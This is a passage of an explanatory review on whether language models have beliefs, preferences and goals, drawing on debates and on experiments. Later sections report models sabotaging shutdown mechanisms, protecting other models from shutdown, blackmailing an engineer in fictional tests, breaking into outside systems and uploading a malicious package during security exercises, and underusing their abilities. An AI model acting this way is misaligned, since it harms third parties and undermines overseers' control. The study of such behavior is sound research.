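One commenter objected that a chess program plans well but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. Either the program doesn't want to win, so planning doesn't require wanting, or it does, so knowing that a system wants something tells us little about how it behaves outside the game. Soares had already described chess as a limited case. The example shows that a claim about what a system wants must specify the obstacles it will overcome as well as the outcome. Chess programs overcome clever moves, but predicting that an AI will resist being switched off means predicting that it will overcome very different obstacles.

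Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, doubted that skill at long tasks implies wanting of the kind that makes AI dangerous. A system that is very good at working out which action would produce the most X may be just as good at doing so for Y if someone asks. For example, the tic-tac-toe program that searches avoids the lines it used to aim for when given the new rules. If a prompt determines what a system pursues, people can change its aim with another prompt, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do so. Christiano thought Soares's argument switched between two meanings of "want". One is true of any system that completes a long task, and the other also implies that the system will undermine tests and safety measures.

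The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that a system which wants only what people prompt it to want would be very safe, but said that it "would still count as wanting things". He thought wanting was a spectrum and that language models with the right prompt, training and scaffold were already some way along it. He proposed first establishing that wanting goes with success at long tasks, and only then arguing about whether people could see and control what future systems want.

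For a prompted agent, "it wants X" and "it wants whatever the prompt asks for" predict the same behavior until somebody changes the prompt.

Another participant described an AI that works on a project for six months while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help the project. The AI might aim only at a good rating for the current hour, even though the arrangement steers toward a result six months away. The participant conceded that the reassuring features of 2023 agents might disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning instead of imitation and human engineering. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more heavily, so the example has become less reassuring.

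### What the two sides expect to happen

Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that a dispute with Shah was not only about the meaning of "goal-directed", because the two sides had different "physical expectations". One side's argument implied that advanced AI would be dangerous, and the other side denied that this followed.

By Grace's test, much of the disagreement between Christiano and Kokotajlo is verbal, though Christiano's disagreement with Soares is about more than words. Christiano and Kokotajlo both expected a prompted agent to find ways around obstacles, and both accepted that a new prompt could redirect it. Christiano suggested it would be clearer to say that language model agents already want things and will become more competent, and Kokotajlo replied that this was almost exactly what he usually told people.

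Grace also explained how two systems can behave alike today and give good reason to expect different behavior tomorrow. She imagined two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other couple is arguing over whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give way. The second car will probably drive off once they agree. People who define goals by behavior can therefore still care about what happens inside a system, because it helps them predict its later behavior.

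Experiments or experience could bear on each of these expectations:

- Halfway through a long job, someone replaces the instruction to get X with an instruction to get Y. If Christiano's description fits the agent, it will pursue Y as skillfully as it pursued X. Soares's second claim implies that very capable agents will tend to keep steering toward targets that no prompt gave them.
- Developers make a model better at long tasks. Soares expects it to become more persistent as a result. Christiano expects wanting to increase with general competence, especially in systems that earn high reward in a wide variety of situations, and sees no special role for the length of the task.
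- An agent pursues something that nobody asked for. Christiano's guess is that this will be reward, or something that regularly accompanies reward. Soares expects a tangle of things that went along with success in training.
- A person tells an agent to stop before it has finished. If its aims come only from its instructions, the new instruction should be enough. An agent with a lasting target of its own should try to get around the person, at least if it is capable enough.

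In the discussion of Soares's argument, one participant tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. They gave a 70 percent chance that by December 1, 2025, AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookstore. They were 85 percent confident that, if this happened, an AI about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. But they couldn't define "tool-like" in a way they expected Soares to accept, and another participant thought a precise definition would take many more scientific insights.

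The person proposing the bet suggested polling AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. Shah's objection about laptops would apply to such a poll, because it would measure respondents' impressions of the system. Counting how often an agent returns to its old target after receiving a new one would avoid that problem.

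## Tests of attributed beliefs and preferences in question answering

Researchers can use some of a language model's answers to attribute a belief or preference to it, then check how well the attribution predicts its other answers, rather than polling people about what the model seems to want. Beliefs are easier to start with, because a question can state the aim so that only the belief has to be inferred.

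### One number behind sixteen answers

Suppose a model reads a patient's profile and believes there is a 15 percent chance that he has chronic kidney disease. It should screen him if its instructions are to screen anyone whose risk is at least 10 percent, but not if the threshold is 20 percent. It should accept a bet that wins nine points if he has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't, because the bet gains 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points on average. If the prize is four points, the model should decline, because the bet loses 0.25 points on average.

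In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models' answers fit together in this way. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were profiles of real patients. The Werewolf cases were transcripts of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the model had to judge one particular player. The social science cases described two conditions of an experiment, and the model had to judge whether the average result would be higher in condition A.

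For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One decision question gave no rule for deciding. The other twelve stated a minimum probability, the relative costs of the two possible mistakes, or the payoffs of a bet. If missing a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one, or if a bet wins r points and risks one, it is worth acting when the probability is at least

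1 / (r + 1).

Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent. The three framings therefore pose the same problems in different words.

Their statistical model assigns each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. If P is the probability that it answers yes to decision question j, then

log [P / (1 − P)] = αⱼ + βⱼ log [z / (1 − z)], with βⱼ > 0.

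Together, α and β determine the belief at which yes and no are equally likely. β also determines how sharply the answers change around that point. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at z = 0.2 and the language model's belief is 0.5. It will answer yes 80 percent of the time if β is 1, and 99.9 percent if β is 5. Smolin and Wilder also assumed that the probabilities the model states scatter around z itself, which fixes the scale.

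Smolin and Wilder restricted the formula because otherwise a single number could encode any behavior, with its first decimal digit giving the answer to the first question, its second digit the answer to the second, and so on. Such a number would be as uninformative as Shah's trivial utility function. In the restricted formula, a stronger belief must make a yes answer more likely. They also tried a more flexible curve and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

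### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some of the cases. In new cases, they estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower.

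For the best models, their stated probability alone gave Smolin and Wilder over 90 percent of the predictive performance they got from all the other answers combined. Asking such a model how likely something is therefore seems a good way to find out what it believes, at least in these domains.

Weaker models were also more sensitive to framing, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. The weaker models' answers still rose and fell together, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not ones that work exactly like probabilities.

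There is a rival description of the kidney cases that mentions no beliefs: the model answers yes more often when the patient is old or has diabetes. This might predict many of the same answers, but it would be no help with Werewolf. To test for carry-over, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate α and β for each question with a shared pair:

log [P / (1 − P)] = α + β (log [z / (1 − z)] − log [τ / (1 − τ)]),

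where τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. They fitted this formula on two domains and tested it on the third, estimating each new z from the model's other answers about the same case. They also left out one of the three framings, and then a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for about 60 to 80 percent of the variance. For weaker models they became much less accurate.

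A capable model answers as a competent analyst would, and a skeptic could still say that this is all it does. But a competent analyst's answers are consistent because they depend on what the analyst believes. The skeptic would have to estimate that belief to predict the model's next answer from this description.

### When the same model reasons differently

Models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can vary each time. Smolin and Wilder studied this in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about 30 cases per domain, five separate times per case, without asking it for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

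About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the model's reasoning led it to suspect a player, for example, its answers afterwards would tend to be high. In a larger version with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, Smolin and Wilder tried to predict the answers that followed one piece from the answers that followed another. These predictions were usually better than chance, but generally worse than predictions from answers that followed the same piece. The weights therefore seem to account for part of a belief and the particular conversation for the rest, so whether it is better to attribute the belief to the weights or to the model in that conversation depends on how exact the prediction has to be.

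### Aims that come from the prompt

These results support attributing beliefs to capable models, and they show that such models can follow the aims they are given. They are not evidence that the models have goals of their own, because the prompts supplied the aims. Twelve of the 13 decision questions specified a threshold, costs or winnings, and the other set a task with an obvious purpose, deciding whether to vote out a suspected werewolf. A model that sensibly accepts a bet at nine to one when prompted may still have no tendency to look for bets.

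Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, came closer to testing for preferences by leaving the costs out. They asked models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 for the probability that a patient was ill. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Leaving deferral aside, a model that minimizes expected cost will diagnose the illness when

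p × (cost of missing an illness) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

A model that starts to diagnose the illness at p = 0.2 therefore treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues estimated this ratio from the models' decisions and found "substantial but imperfect" consistency. But when they asked the models to state the ratio they were using, the answers did not match their decisions well. The models also had trouble adopting a different ratio when a prompt specified one.

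The inferred costs describe a preference that the prompt did not specify, and they predict decisions better than the models' self-reports do. But they describe only how a model carries out a task that someone else set.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences about the world in general. They described 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

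They then fitted a utility function that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². According to this function, the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, but the function uses only 1,000 numbers. If it correctly predicts choices that played no part in the fitting, it has found a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

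Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit models' choices better as the models became more capable. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random between each pair would make a quarter of all triples cycles, but for the largest models fewer than 1 percent were. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

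Mazeika and colleagues attributed some disturbing preferences to GPT-4o. They estimated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They concluded that value systems had emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

A rival description is that a model picks whatever people generally consider better. This would predict many of the choices, since most people would rather see poverty fall than receive a kayak. It also fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. But it does not predict that GPT-4o would rank lives by nationality.

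It is also unclear whose preferences these are. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians, its utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One line in the prompt was enough to produce a different utility function from the same weights. However, the personas may share some mechanisms. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on the usual assistant's choices could also predict and influence the choices of other personas.

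### What happens when "no preference" is an option

A month after *Utility Engineering* appeared, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* that preferences like these can depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. They tested five leading models on survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In another test, models judged cover letters written in different cultural tones. Their preferences shifted, sometimes greatly, when the prompt asked for reasons before the rating.

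Khan and colleagues then retested GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair of countries, so all 11 countries received the same score.

In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options or put long stretches of computer code before the question. But the model still had to choose one of two outcomes, so these checks could not show the effect of adding a neutral option.

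They did have a way to detect indifference. A model with no preference between two outcomes often picks "A" whichever outcome comes first, and averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 result. If GPT-4o had been completely indifferent between countries, its choices should have averaged out instead of forming a ranking. Training may simply have taught it to answer "No preference" when a comparison is offensive, or its preference may be so slight that it affects the choice only when nothing else does. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

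Other results also depend on the setting. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favored equal splits when dividing money and were more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. Hiding the social context changed the models' choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences estimated from one-off choices with those from strategic games. Estimates from one setting did not transfer directly to the other, and concern about inequality explained little in either.

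Models' answers can also become incoherent when they have to give a number. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge, for example, how much a described person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were judging someone else's preferences, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a model that chooses consistently between pairs of options would be equally consistent about amounts.

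### Do stated preferences predict what a model does?

Preferences would matter much more if they also predicted behavior outside the questions used to measure them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank possible recipients of donations. Comparing the recipients in pairs and ranking them all at once gave very similar orders, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. When asked in separate conversations to advise a user on where to donate, each model gave advice that closely followed its own ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice involving recipients they ranked low.

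Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences. But the preferences only had to carry over from one question, which charity a model prefers, to a very similar one, which charity it recommends. Slama and colleagues used a less similar task, a reading test in which correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. In a summary of the study, they put the differences in favor of preferred recipients at under one percentage point. They found no effect on longer tasks that required tools.

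In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted about 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The preferences again included unequal values for human lives. According to the forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which describes the experiment, models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than Western Europeans.

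Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

| Prompt for the first entry | Prompt for the second entry | First entry judged better |
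|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The percentages exclude ties. The first result is no better than chance, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the models' work compared with a competition with nothing at stake. The models could have done better, since urging them to try harder improved their work. Letting them reason before writing the essay made no difference.

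Zhou and Ackerman concluded that the fitted utilities are not desires that motivate the models as similar preferences might motivate an animal. One could object that a surgeon who likes one patient more than another still operates on both with equal care. The models might also have doubted that the sponsor existed, although they did worse work when told that the outcome would be harmful. Still, "it wants to save these people" did not predict how well the models wrote, while "it wants to do what the user asks, unless that would cause harm" fits all four results in the table.

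There is some evidence on the other side. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted with a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. A preference may show only with a different kind of task or a different measure of effort.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticized most earlier studies for asking models about outcomes they would never face. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. When the choice was between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, which also had fewer cycles in their preferences (such as preferring A to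 B, B to C, and C to A).

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Their favorites were questions that Wang and colleagues made by letting models write freely and then working out what question would produce a similar text. The researchers call this a preference for "leisure".

A simpler explanation is that a model picks the question whose answer it was already likely to write, much as GPT-4 erred toward likely sentences in McCoy and colleagues' cipher tests. This explains the aversion to tedium less well, because a long alphabetical list is very predictable text. But a long list also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so the model may be avoiding errors rather than boredom. One could test this by offering it long tasks that are dull but almost impossible to get wrong, such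 as copying the same word 160 times.

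## Tests of attributed goals in agents carrying out tasks

If models avoid tedious work when they can choose, they may also cut corners in the middle of a job. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested eight models for this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They defined goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They stated the goal in the prompt, so nobody had to infer it.

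### Ability and effort

The models worked in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but every reading contained a random error with a standard deviation of ten percent. In the simplest task, it had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues also asked each model, as a task of its own, to estimate the height of a single block. From its errors there, they simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. The score is

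GD = (A − R) / (F − R),

where A is the average height of the towers the model built, F is the average height it would reach by fully using its abilities, and R is the average for blocks picked at random.

When there are five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimeters and the best pair averages 17.5. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimeters, but the towers it actually builds average only 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring allows.

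Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a task that called for two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then started building without taking more.

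The score separates lack of effort from lack of skill. In one task, the models had to plan two equal towers and build them while the software replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes showed them irrelevant Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o could build towers almost perfectly when told what to build, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan, so it scored lower than they did relative to its skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made about as many mistakes as expected from their separate skills.

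The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Everitt and colleagues also knocked down a half-built tower and recorded whether the model would start again, and the order was similar except for the Gemini models. How hard a model tries therefore seems to be fairly consistent across tasks, at least those with blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

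"It wants the tallest tower" predicts which blocks a model will try to use, but overestimates how carefully it will choose them. A better description might be "it wants a tall tower without taking long over it". Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to keep their output short and finish promptly. Adding a preference for saving time is worthwhile only if it also predicts something new. For example, a model with that preference should measure the blocks more often if the prompt says it must wait an hour before submitting its answer anyway.

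The method also assumes that models perform as well as they can on the small tasks. If a model underperforms on those too, the simulation underestimates its ability, and its score comes out too high.

### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a goal still predicts an agent's behavior when its surroundings change. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a full text map of a maze and told it to walk to a marked square, one step at a time.

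The researchers first mirrored the maze, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes should not matter to an agent that wants to reach the goal square, but at least one of them would probably have hurt an agent that habitually favored certain directions. None detectably affected the agent's performance. Larger mazes and more walls made it less accurate. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

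Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked the key up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves took it toward the key. In a different maze, which had two equally short routes, the agent took the route with a useless key about two-thirds of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, one can still attribute the goal to the agent and add a regular mistake, as with GPT-4's drift toward likely sentences when it decoded ciphers. The description "It wants to reach the square but drifts toward keys" is still short. One could test this by replacing the key with an object that has no role in games, such as a spoon. If the agent also drifted toward the spoon, the mistake would involve unusual objects in general.

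The agent may have made some of its mistakes while heading for the goal with false beliefs about the maze. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's activations before it started reasoning, and the probe labeled around 70 percent of the squares correctly. They then worked out the best moves on this reconstructed map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the reconstructed one.

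That figure needs some caution. The agent had only four possible moves, and often more than one was best, so some of its mistakes would count as best moves by chance even on a poor map. For every size of maze, the real map also predicted the agent's moves at least as well as the reconstructed one. Altering activations in a single layer did not change the agent's moves. The researchers had to alter all the layers at once to change them, so the agent may not have been using the information that the probe read.

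Another probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 66 percent of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its predictions of the next five moves were more accurate with activations recorded before the reasoning, but were still right only 7 percent of the time. Guessing would be right about 0.1 percent of the time, so the activations contain a faint trace of a plan.

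### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

The agent's drift toward keys is a consistent mistake. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error is consistent in this way, using the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the tendency to be wrong in the same direction every time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

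Suppose someone tells two agents to buy a bicycle for $300 and runs each a hundred times. The first pays $340 on average, with a standard deviation of $20, and the second pays $320 on average, with a standard deviation of $40. Both have a mean squared error of 2,000, since 40² + 20² = 20² + 40², but variance accounts for 20 percent of the first agent's error and 80 percent of the second's. One can predict the first agent's next purchase fairly well by supposing that it aims at something other than $300, such as keeping sellers happy. Supposing a different goal would not help much in predicting the second agent's next purchase.

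Hägele and colleagues connect this to Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 hot mess theory of intelligence, the idea that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. In an artificial environment they built to check their findings, variance came to account for most of the error as models got larger. They expect failures of this type to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong objective.

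If that is right, attributing a hidden goal to a model will often be a poor way to predict its errors. But the measure only concerns errors. An agent that pays exactly $300 in 99 of 100 runs and a random price in the remaining one is very well described as wanting to pay $300, although almost all of its error is variance. A consistent error also doesn't require a goal, since a faulty kitchen scale can be wrong by the same amount every time.

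Averaging over runs can also hide goals that last for a single run. If half the runs produced a buyer who gives in to every seller and the other half a buyer who never gives in, prices would vary widely across runs, and most of the error would count as variance. But within each run, a goal inferred from the buyer's early moves would predict the later ones very well. Each conversation would then have a stable goal about the price, even though the weights would not.

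### Wanting to stay on or wanting to finish

Some widely reported behavior of agents suggests a goal that nobody gave them. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a report by Palisade Research, describes agents that had to solve a series of math problems and learned partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Three models sabotaged it at least once even when the instructions said to allow the shutdown.

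o3's behavior is consistent with wanting to stay on, but also with only wanting to finish the problems, which it could not do once the computer was off. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish between these goals in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version, asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown. They ran each condition 1,000 times and counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately.

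| What the researchers told the model | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 percent figure overstates how often the model resisted, because the strict count treats saving its work or submitting early as refusals. The last two rows are the most useful, because an agent that wanted to survive should have resisted harder when it learned that a newer model would replace it, and it had just as much reason to resist after the problems as before them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions.

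Gemini may also have been treating the shutdown message as part of the challenge. Its written reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the runs where it did not comply, and in 89 percent of the noncompliant runs where it had advance warning. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

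Palisade's later experiments were less reassuring. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some of which kept subverting the shutdown to complete a simple task. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions mostly reduced the resistance, but Grok 4's rose from 93 to 97 percent. When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clearer instructions in their own setup, these worked less well than the instructions DeepMind had written. Small differences in wording evidently matter a lot, so a strong and steady desire to survive is unlikely, though a mild one is possible.

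In the discussion of the Google DeepMind experiment, one participant suggested instead that the model may realize that staying on would help with its task, but care more about explicit instructions. This reading also fits all five rows of the table. It implies that an agent doesn't need a lasting wish to survive in order to resist being switched off, because nearly any task gives it a new reason to resist. One of the researchers accepted that models reason this way about particular tasks, but thought the danger much smaller if a sentence in the prompt can override that reasoning. The participant doubted that anyone could write a sentence for every such case.

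The descriptions are easier to tell apart when the threatened system is a different model. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work by another Google DeepMind team, which found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goals. It also describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had previously dealt with on friendly terms, even though the prompts did not stress any goal. "It wants to finish its task" explains this behavior less naturally, although the model could have been playing the part of a loyal colleague.

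### Beliefs and goals in the cybersecurity incidents

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic applied the same kind of test to harm that had already happened. During four security exercises, Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

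In July 2026, Anthropic had explained three of the incidents by saying that the models apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. At least three descriptions fit what it did:

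- It believed that the systems were fake, and wanted to finish the exercise without harming anyone real.
- It suspected that the systems were real, and wanted to finish the exercise whatever the harm.
- It had no settled view, and carried on with what it was already doing.

All three explanations also fit most of what the model wrote. An agent that wants to finish has a reason to tell itself that nobody will get hurt, and an agent that is merely continuing what it started will repeat what it wrote earlier. Anthropic therefore restarted the models from chosen points with altered evidence. The table shows how often they still acted against the outside systems.

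| Model | What Anthropic added | Still acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that they were real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

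With the signs of reality, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, yet it acted as often as before. This counts against the first description. The next row counts against the second, because a model that didn't care about harm would have ignored the flat statement. Mythos 5 instead gave up its original route every time, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

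Another test supports the third description. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three turns since. Its own recent activity apparently influenced it more than an instruction from a few turns earlier. A next-token predictor might well behave this way, since a transcript full of intrusion usually continues with more of it. But this tendency doesn't explain how the model got past obstacles it had never met before. When it could not register with the repository, it spent most of the run trying different ways until it succeeded.

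The results for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest a different belief. It recognized that its target was a real company, so evidence of this did not change its behavior. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's and its site was accessible. When Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack and whether that authorization covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. "It wants to finish the exercise and believes it may attack this target" describes Opus 4.7 well, except that the model hardly ever checked whether it was allowed to attack.

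The other two models sometimes quit or tried to. An unreleased research model lost access to its target partway through and went looking for it on the internet. Anthropic replayed the run with an instruction that allowed the model to end an impossible task without penalty, and in every replay the model ended the task within four turns of losing the target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise, but a faulty setup kept it from stopping. It tried seven more times while it broke into someone else's systems. Given these attempts, it would be odd to say that it wanted to complete the exercise at any cost.

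Dennett's method starts by assuming that a system believes the relevant truths it has had the chance to learn. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this of only one percent. If a system's aims shape its conclusions, one cannot work out its beliefs first and then use them to infer its desires. The tests in which a model's stated probability predicted most of its decisions used single questions, where the model had no long stretch of work to protect.

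Tools for reading the models' activations gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had unwritten doubts, but Anthropic considered these results inconclusive. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such tools may soon matter more, because investigators would have less text from which to infer beliefs.

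Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, but it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. In all these tests, Mythos 5 can be described as wanting to finish and being too ready to accept reasons to continue. This description also fits its behavior in other work. Anthropic set up simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and system maintenance that a model could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

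### How far trained character carries over

Developers try to give their models lasting aims and scruples, and researchers can also test how well these predict behavior in unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did the right thing, but this only reduced misbehavior on the test from 22 to 15 percent. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3 percent.

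But the training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits that used other situations. After the training, one could predict that the model wouldn't blackmail people in that test, but not that it would act on better values in general.

A quite different set of examples worked better. In these, a person facing an ethical problem asked the model for advice, so the model had nothing to gain and no tools to use. With about 3 million tokens of such conversations, Kutasov and colleagues matched the result that had taken 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and the model also did better in the audits. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

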